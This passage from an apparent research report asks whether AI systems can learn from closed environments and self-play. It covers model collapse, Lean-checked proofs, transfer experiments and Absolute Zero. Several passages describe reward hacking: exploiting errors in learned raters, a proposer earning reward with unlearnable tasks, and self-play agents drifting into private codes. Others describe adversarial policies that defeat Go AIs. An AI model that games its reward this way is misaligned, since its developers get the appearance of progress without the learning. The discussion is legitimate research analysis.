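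Chess meets all three conditions well, but ordinary language meets the feedback condition badly. Schaul finds none of the signals that developers use to train language models sufficient. Predicting the next word of a human text gives reliable feedback, but being good at prediction isn't the same as being useful, and the texts run out. Human ratings reflect what people want, but they come from outside, so a system that keeps collecting them isn't closed. A program that has learned to imitate the ratings can run inside a closed system, but the agent can exploit its mistakes, as in the essay example.

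Schaul still thinks a closed system that works in language could go far beyond its initial knowledge. He imagines a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates and his disciples, who carry on their discussion undisturbed for thousands of years and never go out to observe anything. By now they might well have developed a good deal of logic and mathematics, but they would be less likely to know the boiling point of mercury.

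### Models trained on their own outputs

The best-known experiments seem to show that systems get worse when they learn from their own data. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that generative models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own outputs, as The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data…* recounts. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

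When models learn only from the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of the original text, and a model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words. The word has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the sample. If it is missing, the model will never produce it, and neither will any later model that learns only from this one. Other rare words vanish in the same way in later generations. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of rare cases as early collapse. In late collapse, the model's outputs cover only a narrow range and no longer resemble the original data.

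The data processing inequality explains why this can't reverse itself. The first model learns from human text, and each later model learns only from the previous model's outputs, so any information about the human text that is lost at one step can't be recovered later. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) therefore calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, meaning data generated by models.

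Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues later found, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), that models tended towards collapse when each generation's outputs replaced the earlier data, but avoided it when the outputs were added to the original data and all the earlier outputs. The result held for several kinds of model and a range of sizes, and they also derived it mathematically for a simple linear model. It makes sense, since a model that still has the original text can relearn a rare word that its predecessor dropped.

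*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes a later proof, by Barzilai and Shamir, that keeping the original data and adding to it avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. The share of real data also matters. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models stayed stable when 90 per cent of each generation's data was fresh and real. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work had implied, and reports evidence that a small fixed share in each round is too little. The most pessimistic result, described in *Context Collapse*, is a proof that in some settings even 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

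Developers nevertheless use synthetic data on a very large scale. The Next Web reports that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens (words or parts of words) and that Nvidia has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion. Such data is useful partly because developers can choose what to generate and discard bad results, whereas in the simplest collapse experiments models trained on unfiltered output.

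AlphaZero also trained exclusively on its own outputs, and it became superhuman. It didn't collapse for two reasons. First, it had no human games to imitate, so it had nothing to forget. Second, the search improved on the network's proposals and the rules determined who had won, so its training data included corrections that a model copying its own text doesn't get.

Model collapse is therefore strong evidence against closed learning by imitation but weak evidence against self-play. It is most relevant to Schaul's closed system that starts with a broad command of human language. Such a system could keep its original texts and still be closed, because it had them from the start, but it could not add new human writing.

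### Mathematics as the favourable case

Mathematics is the subject in which a closed system has the best chance of learning a lot. Its results follow from axioms, so they can be proved without observing the world, and a computer can check the proofs. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. An AI that is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof therefore can't earn the reward with an argument that merely sounds convincing.

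AI systems made great progress with this kind of feedback in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives the timeline. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once.

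On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Their positions determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Members of the Lean community confirmed the next day that it was correct.

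They also had to confirm that Alpöge and Claude had proved the right thing. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the statement it is given, but people write that statement and can get it wrong, so even here the feedback depends on them. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis…* (2026) describes how two independent tools compared the theorem with the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean.

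The checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. An agent rewarded for every new theorem could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever. Schaul's imaginary system avoids this by rewarding only proofs of statements on a given list.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates what Finzi and colleagues mean by information that comes from computing. A short program could have found the proof by listing every possible text in order of length and checking each one in Lean. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would therefore have learned nothing from Alpöge and Claude's work, but everyone else did, because the hypothesis had been open for 167 years.

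But Claude had already learned from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics, so the proof did not come from a closed system that started from nothing. Alpöge also guided the work. In his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. He calls the argument a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument on a related problem. Earlier AI results also owed much to human work. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many ideas people had already toyed with, although the full proof struck him at first glance as completely different.

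People also spent years writing the definitions and theorems in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A system that began with only Lean's axioms would first have to invent complex numbers and find a reason to study them.

The 2026 results show only that an AI with human knowledge can find a huge amount of new mathematics when it has reliable feedback. Every step in the proofs follows from the axioms, so a closed system could in principle have found them without observing the physical world. No one yet knows whether it could do so in a reasonable time without a head start from human mathematicians. AlphaZero learned chess without a head start, but chess has a fixed goal and a few thousand possible moves, whereas a mathematician can define any object and ask any question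 about it.

### What has to come from outside

A fact that could have been otherwise, such as the height of Mount Everest, is *contingent information*. The prime numbers aren't contingent, because they are the same in every possible world. The data processing inequality applies in full to contingent information, so a system in a closed environment can't work out such a fact unless information about it was there from the beginning.

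The amount of missing information may be surprisingly small. Suppose a mind in a sealed simulation knew that people outside had 1,000 words for 1,000 things, and only had to find out which word went with which thing. There are 1,000! ways to match them, so it would need about 8,500 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. The mind could not work out the right matching from inside the simulation, however much it computed, but a short dictionary would supply it.

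Schaul's condition of good feedback doesn't solve this problem. A program inside the simulation could teach the mind English words by grading its guesses, but only if somebody had already put those words in the program.

Silver makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which a language model is taken back to a time when people believed the Earth was flat. If the model could not interact with the real world, Silver argues, it would go on believing in a flat Earth, even if it kept improving its own code. A system that could investigate the world for itself might discover the truth.

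A model trained only on texts by people who believed the Earth was flat is limited by the information in those texts, which may exceed what the writers knew. If sailors had recorded that ships disappear hull first over the horizon, and astronomers that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round, a good enough reasoner could work out from these records that the Earth is a globe, without any new data. More reasoning would not help if the texts contained only the opinion that the Earth is flat.

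Richard Sutton has another reason for thinking the outside world is needed, the *big world hypothesis*, which he and Khurram Javed proposed in 2024. It holds that in many decisions the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains their argument that faster computers would not close the gap, because the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. This is presumably in part because the world contains the other computers. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a mathematical version, in which an agent that is part of its environment is always limited relative to it, however large the agent becomes. If the hypothesis is right, an agent can never finish learning about the world and has to keep correcting its approximations as it meets new situations.

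Sutton and Javed conclude that synthetic data is "a big mistake". In a podcast in August 2026, Sutton said that nobody can generate such data about other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" compared with the real one. He also objected that somebody has to decide what data to generate, so a process that was supposed to do without human judgement still relies on it. The Next Web points out that these objections are weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

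A closed environment can be inexhaustible, so size alone is not a decisive objection to simulations. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes artificial environments in which a larger agent always does better and a limited agent should never stop learning, and gives an example based on a system that can carry out any computation. The stronger part of Sutton's case is that a closed environment won't contain the particular minds, markets and diseases that exist outside it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also raises a more hopeful possibility, that large models are converging on the underlying process that generates reality. An agent trained in a simulation built from such models might then cope with the real world immediately. But those models would have learned from real data, so the simulation would contain information from the outside world before it was closed.

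Sutton and Silver, who together made the case for learning from experience, now appear to disagree about whether a simulation can provide it. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience, while Silver's company plans to teach its superlearner in an artificial world. Silver's flat-Earth example raises a problem for that plan. If the programmers of a simulated world believed that the Earth was flat, a superlearner that explored all of it would conclude the same.

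## Whether skills learned in a closed environment transfer

A system in a closed environment can't discover facts about the outside world, but many useful skills don't depend on such facts. Someone who has learned to break a problem into cases, or to notice that a pattern repeats, can use that skill almost anywhere. *Transfer* means using what a system learned on some tasks to do better on different ones. AlphaZero showed no transfer between games. Some later systems have transferred skills, but only to new tasks in the same simulation. Another has transferred a skill from the output of computer programs to English text.

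### Predicting natural data without having seen any

That last experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing this report's question directly. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) started from two neural networks with random weights. One network, the *generator*, wrote short computer programs. A computer ran them, and the other network, the *learner*, tried to predict their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

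The programs use a language with eight basic instructions, such as "add one to this memory cell" and "print this cell", plus ten abbreviations for common combinations. Any string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which gives the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, .... Apart from limits on memory and running time, the language can express any computation, so the closed environment is close to the space of all programs.

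Most programs are useless for training, so the generator needs a reward that favours the good ones. Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a generator could exploit that by printing random bytes. They settled on a reward for programs that extend what the learner has been learning:

*r* = |⟨∇L(*y*; θ), *P* ⊙ (θ′ − θ)⟩|

L(*y*; θ) is the learner's error on the program's output *y*, and ∇L lists how that error would change if each weight went up slightly. θ is the learner's current weights, and θ′ is its weights from halfway through the training so far. *P* rescales each weight's contribution, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

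Suppose a learner has only two weights, which have recently risen by 3 and 1, so that θ′ − θ is (−3, −1). If a program's output would be easier to predict with a higher first weight, its ∇L might be (−2, 0), and the reward, ignoring *P*, is 6. If the learner has already mastered the output, ∇L is (0, 0) and the reward is zero. For random output, ∇L points in an arbitrary direction, such as (1, −3), which also gives a reward of zero. A real network has so many weights that an arbitrary direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one the weights have been moving in, so the reward is close to zero.

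Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on plenty of natural data, though it had never trained on any. The table gives the average number of bits it needed per byte. Lower is better, and blind guessing among all 256 values takes 8 bits. The figures are for groups of four small models with about a million weights each.

| Data | Self-play | Rewards shuffled among the programs | Programs written at random |
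|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.73 | 7.94 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Formal proofs | 3.38 | 4.39 | 7.39 |
| Code in the language C | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| Photographs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play helped on everything except random bytes, which are unpredictable. The improvement came from finding better programs, since training on random programs from the same language gave much worse results. Reversing the sign of the reward made the learner do worse than blind guessing, at 10.62 bits for text.

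Absolute performance is still poor. Predicting English from letter frequencies alone would take roughly four and a half bits per byte, and a large language model needs about one. The self-play learner had no knowledge of English in its weights, so it could use only what it inferred from the passage it was given. The DNA figure is also less impressive than it looks. That file uses eight symbols, the four bases in capital and small letters, so a predictor that used only this fact would need 3 bits. One that also used the long runs of capitals and small letters could get close to 2 without any knowledge of genes.

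### How the results improve with computing power

Cowsik and colleagues also trained larger models for longer and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computing power:

L(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the loss in bits per byte, *C* is the computing power used, *E* is the floor that the loss approaches, and *A* is a constant. The exponent *α* sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. For text, *α* was 0.123, so using ten times the computing power cuts the gap between the loss and the floor by about a quarter.

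Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. Self-play also had a higher exponent than direct training for 8-bit audio (0.26 against 0.12 to 0.14) and a much higher one for DNA (0.435 against 0.01 to 0.06), but a lower one for C code (0.116 against 0.17). For photographs, which method had the higher exponent depended on the order in which the file listed the colours.

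A higher exponent doesn't make self-play a better way to learn English, because the floors differ. If a self-play model's floor were 4 bits, no amount of computing would get it to the level of a model that needs 1 bit. The exponents still matter because they show that the system kept getting better at predicting data it had never seen, even though it had no new information coming in and might have been expected to stop improving early.

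Learners trained on random programs from the same space as the self-play programs improved much more slowly, partly because random programs rarely do anything interesting. The self-play generator wrote programs for geometric sequences by round 256 and for Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences by round 512. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million random programs, equivalent to more than 53,000 rounds of self-play, and found none that produced any of these four kinds of sequence. The later self-play programs had higher epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed, and a fresh learner trained on them predicted text, audio and images better.

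The other comparison was with data from randomly generated grammars, which are sets of rules that build long sequences out of nested parts. People designed this kind of data with language in mind, and it beat self-play on text and code. Self-play was far better on images, music, audio and speech. So a human designer who knows what a system will face can still prepare it better than self-play can, at least at this scale, but self-play prepares it for more kinds of data.

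### Learning a rule from examples

A learner can improve its prediction scores in trivial ways, such as by learning which bytes are common, so tests of *in-context learning* are more informative. In these tests, the learner sees several worked examples of an unfamiliar task and then completes a new example, without any change to its weights. With enough examples, it was almost always right when reversing a string, keeping track of a stack (a pile where the last item added is the first removed) and looking up values in a dictionary it had just seen. It also learned to pick out the largest or smallest of several numbers and to add two numbers, starting again from 0 after 255.

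It learned addition gradually. At first it guessed common bytes, then it tried copying numbers from the examples. When that failed, it spread its guesses widely. After about four examples, it began to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after about eight, the first four as well. Learners trained on random programs showed almost no ability of this kind. Those trained on grammars were good at the dictionary task but weak at most of the others.

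The learner picked up an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, which is modest evidence of generality in Chollet's sense. But short programs often add, copy and compare, and its training presumably included many sequences that used these operations. We can infer little from its addition score about whether it could learn the rules of a board game from a similar number of examples.

Early training on self-generated data also made later learning faster. Cowsik and colleagues further trained a self-play learner with 24.4 million weights on natural data, alongside an identical network that started from random weights. The self-play learner needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish learning, while the other network needed 496 million. For images, they needed 421 million and 588 million tokens respectively. These figures exclude the self-play training. By the end, the difference in loss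 between the two networks had become small, so self-play mostly reduced the amount of natural data needed.

### Universal structure and contingent information

Why should printing number sequences help with music? Cowsik and colleagues suggest that training data supplies two things. One is contingent information, such as the spelling of English words. The other is *universal structure*, meaning patterns that turn up in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. They divide the loss accordingly:

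L = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*c^β + *C*/*D*u^γ

*N* is the size of the model, *D*c is the effective amount of contingent information it has received, and *D*u is the effective amount of universal structure. *C* is now a constant. In ordinary training, more text increases both *D*c and *D*u. In self-play, only *D*u can grow, so the contingent term never shrinks and adds to the floor.

The equation accounts for both the steady improvement and the high floor. It also suggests that much of what language models learn from enormous amounts of text may be universal structure, which they could in principle learn from computation alone. Cowsik and colleagues are rightly cautious about this. The equation is a plausible way to read their results, but the results don't confirm it, because they measured the total loss and not its parts, and a system might reach similar exponents for unrelated reasons.

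A model with a long enough memory could get around the higher floor by reading a thousand pages of an unknown language and learning the contingent facts as it went, without any change to its weights. But these models could take in only about 4,000 bytes, less than two printed pages.

All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, whereas leading language models have many thousands of times more, and nobody has shown that the curves continue that far. The experiment was also not perfectly closed in Schaul's sense. The researchers chose four settings, including the learning rate and the batch size, by checking which values gave the lowest loss on web text and DNA. But this let in very little outside information. If there were ten options for each setting, the choice among 10,000 combinations would convey about 13 bits, slightly less than three random letters. The concern applies even less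 to the results for images, music and audio, which played no part in choosing these settings.

A larger human contribution was the reward itself, which the researchers picked after trying several others.

### Agents trained on many simulated tasks

The learner in that experiment predicts but doesn't act. The best-known evidence on agents that act is older and comes from DeepMind's XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates the landscapes, objects and goals. An agent receives camera images of the world and a short description of its goal, such as getting near a purple ball or keeping another player away from it.

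In 2021 DeepMind reported training agents in XLand on 3.4 million different tasks across about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The training software kept adjusting its choice of tasks so that they were neither too easy nor too hard. DeepMind then tested the agents on tasks held back from training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Without further training, the agents made some progress on nearly all the generated test tasks, and they often experimented with objects until something worked. On some difficult new tasks, they did well after half an hour of extra training, while agents that started from scratch learned nothing.

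AdA (Adaptive Agent) followed in 2023. DeepMind enlarged the space of possible tasks to more than 10⁴⁰ and added hidden rules. For instance, touching a ball with a cube might turn both into a pyramid. The agent got several attempts at the same task. Its weights were now fixed, but it remembered its earlier attempts, so it could use the first to find out the rules and later ones to apply them. On new tasks that people had designed, it improved within minutes, about as fast as human players.

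If generality means efficient learning, AdA is a much better candidate than AlphaZero, because it could learn a new set of rules in a few attempts and, like AlphaZero, did so without human examples. Long training in simulation can make a system quick to learn, which was the main thing a defender of closed learning had to show.

But every test took place in XLand, with the same physics, controls and kinds of object that AdA had trained with, and the designers of the test tasks knew the training tasks well. Nobody showed that AdA could learn a card game, or stack dishes in a real kitchen, any faster than an untrained agent could. AdA had gone beyond local generalization on Chollet's scale, but only within a space its developers had designed.

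Later work has mostly increased the number and variety of training tasks. In 2025 Kinetix, a project from Oxford, trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, and the agent then solved some puzzles that people had designed. Language models can now write the environments too. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies that found that adding more environments improves generalization more reliably than using more computing power on a fixed set. But researchers have also largely moved from agents that start with random weights to language models already trained on a great deal of text.

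### From board games to mathematics problems

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a language model that plays games against itself gets better at anything else. The researchers trained several models on three small games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which has two players, three cards and one round of betting. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and were rewarded only for winning. The researchers then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

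The average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent after training on games that contained no mathematics questions. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that the model used some of the same methods in the games and in mathematics. By the end of training, it divided the problem into cases in 72 per cent of its games and 71 per cent of its mathematics answers. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of answers, as one would expect, since few mathematics questions involve betting.

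These results are striking for such simple games. The model may only have learned to answer in the required form, which would explain the results at least as well as the idea that poker taught it to reason. A "base" model is trained to continue text and has had little training in answering questions, so it often performs far below its ability. Before the self-play, this one won 17.5 per cent of its games of noughts and crosses against a Google model, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5 per cent. It can't have understood the game less well than a random player, so it probably kept failing to give a legal move in the required form.

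The base model won 0.2 per cent of the time at Pig, a dice game that was not part of the training. After self-play on any one of the three training games, it won about 98 per cent of the time. The ordinary version of the model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, also won about 98 per cent. Across six games, that version averaged 57.6 per cent and the best self-play model averaged 59.5. The self-play may mainly have taught the base model to use abilities it already had.

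Models with more prior training gained much less, which supports this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had already learned to reason at length improved by 1.4. But Liu and colleagues also found evidence against it. Training against an opponent that moved at random gave no benefit, and training against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play did, so practice at producing answers isn't enough by itself.

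Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) later tried to repeat the result in *Stratagem*. They ran the *SPIRAL* software on the same base model, and its score on one mathematics contest fell from 50 per cent to 45, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The contest has only 40 questions, so a five-point drop is two questions, and neither result is strong evidence by itself.

Feng and colleagues think that rewarding wins doesn't separate reusable methods from tricks. A player may win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible cases and working out the average gain, and only the second habit helps with algebra. They therefore had GPT-4 rate how abstract the reasoning in each game was, and gave more weight to games with high ratings. Their model reached 60 per cent on the same contest. But GPT-4 was trained on human writing, so this improvement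 came partly from outside the game.

*GameSmith*, the largest of these studies, separates the effect of self-play from the effect of imitating another model. It used 29 families of games: three from *SPIRAL* and 26 new two-player games that a language model wrote and other software checked. Li and colleagues first trained each model to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-32B, as it played these games against itself and explained its moves. Each model then trained by playing against itself. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

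| Model | Before | After copying the larger model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from copying the larger model's explanations. Copying accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points the first model gained, and self-play never added more than 2.8. The larger model had learned to reason from human text and from its developers' training, and some of that was passed on through its explanations. Mistral-Nemo improved more with ordinary reasoning problems than with games, scoring 53.7.

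The most useful finding for closed learning is that training on a greater variety of games helped. With the amount of copied play held constant, the first model scored 59.1 after seeing 4 families of games and 63.5 after seeing 23. A thousand examples spread over all 29 families did about as well as several thousand. This agrees with XLand, where practice on many different tasks produced more transfer than a lot of practice on a few.

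Other studies also find some transfer from games and puzzles, usually to similar tasks. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that a model that can process images got better at mathematics and other subjects after playing Snake and a game about rotating objects, though it did not play against itself. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which practice at Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's planning and its performance on a simulated shopping site. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated puzzles, training on some puzzles improved performance on others of the same type, but for games performance rose only from zero to 3.3 per cent.

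All these models were trained on a large part of the internet before they played their first game. Self-play seems to have made them better at using what they had already learned. No one has tested whether poker or similar games could teach a network that starts with random weights anything about algebra.

### Opponents and partners from outside

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from Go programs, even though they were tested on almost the same task they had trained on. KataGo, a free program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit but had no access to its weights, and its training used less than 14 per cent as much computing power as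 KataGo's.

The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs easily beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to form a group of stones that loops round and joins up with itself, and then surrounds the loop. KataGo seems not to detect the danger until the whole group is about to be captured. More calculation helped only a little. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten million positions before each move.

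Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports the same weakness in at least five other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. An average player who has been told about the strategy can anticipate it, so the programs fail at something that people find easy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

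- KataGo's developers had started some of its training games from positions that occur in the attack. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries soon found variations. One beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games at a superhuman setting, though in only 27 per cent when KataGo searched sixteen times as much, as *Beyond the Board* reports. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games even with that much search. A third used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
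- Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo learned to beat each new adversary and the adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, still won 81 per cent of games at a moderate level of search.
- Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type used in language models, and trained a new program from scratch. It reached professional strength and had the same weakness.

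The last result suggests that the cause is self-play itself. A program that plays only copies of itself may never see a position in which it misjudges groups, because neither side plays the moves that lead to one. Self-play can also cycle through strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player learns to beat rock but forgets how to beat scissors. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the usual remedy of including older versions of the program among its opponents. This helps with forgetting but can't expose the program to a strategy that no version ever used.

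These attacks are a harsh test, since no one can probe a grandmaster's brain millions of times for blind spots, and people might have some that are equally embarrassing. KataGo also remains superhuman against anyone who plays normally. But the attempts to repair it are stronger evidence of poor generalization than the original defeat. A person who has understood why one loop of stones is in danger will recognise the danger in a bigger loop, or in one with a different shape inside. KataGo had to learn many of these variations separately, so it failed at even local generalization in a game it had played many millions of times.

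Something similar happens in much simpler games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker stopped agents that had learned small poker games by self-play from using a few chosen moves. The agents played badly without those moves, and further training did not fix this. The extra damage compared with removing moves at random grew with the size of the poker game.

Working with people is harder to learn from self-play than competing with them. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Agents that maximise their winnings learn to accept any offer above zero, so an agent that has only played copies of itself will offer a penny. Most people would refuse it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses this example to argue that self-play without human language or contact is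 unpromising if the aim is to communicate well with people. Two copies of an agent also have no reason to keep to English if they can invent a code that suits their game better. Neither behaviour is a mistake within the game. The rules don't determine how people react to an unfair offer, so an agent has to learn that from people.

### What kind of transfer is still missing

The evidence shows that a closed learner can be good at tasks it didn't train on. AdA learned new rules in minutes, and Cowsik and colleagues' learner used patterns from its own programs to predict music. If generality belongs to the learning method, these results count strongly in favour of closed learning.

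They count for less on the other two views. AdA acts but has been tested only in its own simulation. Cowsik and colleagues' learner handles many kinds of natural data, but it only predicts the next byte and predicts English badly. The models in *SPIRAL* and *GameSmith* can answer questions about the world, but they learned to do so from human writing. Nobody has yet built a system that starts with random weights, trains only on its own data, and then learns a wide range of practical tasks outside its training environment with little further experience.

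The experiments suggest how one might try to make skills transfer. Variety helped in XLand and in *GameSmith*, and a generator that adapted to its learner was far better than random programs. Results in Go suggest that a system also needs opponents or problems that copies of itself would never produce. Designers could include some of these in a closed environment, but they would have to know in advance what the system would miss.

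## Who sets the goals and tasks

The designers of a closed environment can't foresee everything a system will need to practise, so it would help if the system could decide this for itself. Some people, including Lyre, go further and consider an AI less general if someone else has to specify its goals.

Forming your own goals can mean several things. Suppose a coach tells a chess pupil to win Saturday's game. The pupil *chooses actions* for this fixed goal when she picks her moves. She *chooses subgoals* if she decides to trap her opponent's bishop first. She *chooses what to practise* if she spends the week on rook endings. She *chooses final ends* if she decides that chess doesn't matter to her and takes up the violin.

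AlphaZero only chooses actions. Its goal, winning, comes from the rules. Its search may find a line of play that traps a bishop, but no part of the program sets this as a target and measures progress towards it. AlphaZero also doesn't decide what to practise. If it keeps losing rook endings, it can't choose to spend a day on them. Its opponent gets stronger as it improves, but only because the opponent is a copy of AlphaZero.

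Some other systems do choose subgoals. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, one part of the system sets targets and another learns to reach them. To cross a maze, for instance, the first part might pick a series of positions, and the second would work out how to get from each to the next. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) notes that people usually define the range of possible subgoals, such as the positions in the maze.

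### How Absolute Zero sets its own tasks

The best-known system that chooses what to practise is a language model that invents programming exercises for itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, started with a pretrained model, so it had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, but they gave it no further problems or solutions written by people. Training repeats four steps:

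1. The model proposes a task by writing a short program and an input for it. It sees a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.
2. A computer runs the program to find the correct output. It rejects programs that crash, that use certain forbidden packages, or that give different outputs when it runs them twice.
3. The same model tries to solve the task several times.
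4. The computer checks the answers. The model earns one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing useful ones, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights using both.

Suppose a program removes repeated numbers from a list and adds up the rest. With the input 2, 2, 5, the output is 7. In a *deduction* task, the model gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. Both 2, 2, 5 and a list containing only 7 are correct, which the computer can confirm by running the program. In an *induction* task, the model gets some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on other examples it wasn't given. The only task the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

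The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate. It is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise it is one minus the success rate. With eight attempts at each task, it works out as follows:

| Correct attempts | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 1 − 1/8 = 7/8 |
| 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

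The solver learns nothing from a task that nobody can solve or from one that it always gets right. The reward formula gives the most to tasks that the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

A proposer could exploit this. Rule 30, the row of cells whose results Finzi and colleagues' networks could not predict, always gives the same output for the same input, so a program that ran it for thousands of steps and printed three cells would pass every check. The solver could only guess, and would be right about one time in eight. The proposer would keep getting a reward of about 7/8 even though the solver learned nothing.

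Absolute Zero nevertheless raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics tests. The model's overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because Absolute Zero used only coding tasks, and models trained on human coding problems had gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

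Absolute Zero generates its own practice tasks, which AlphaZero doesn't do. But people chose the programming language, the three types of task and the formula that sets the reward for proposing a task.

### Whether the improvement lasts

In principle, a system that sets itself harder and harder tasks could keep improving as long as it had computing power. Most attempts so far have stalled after a few rounds.

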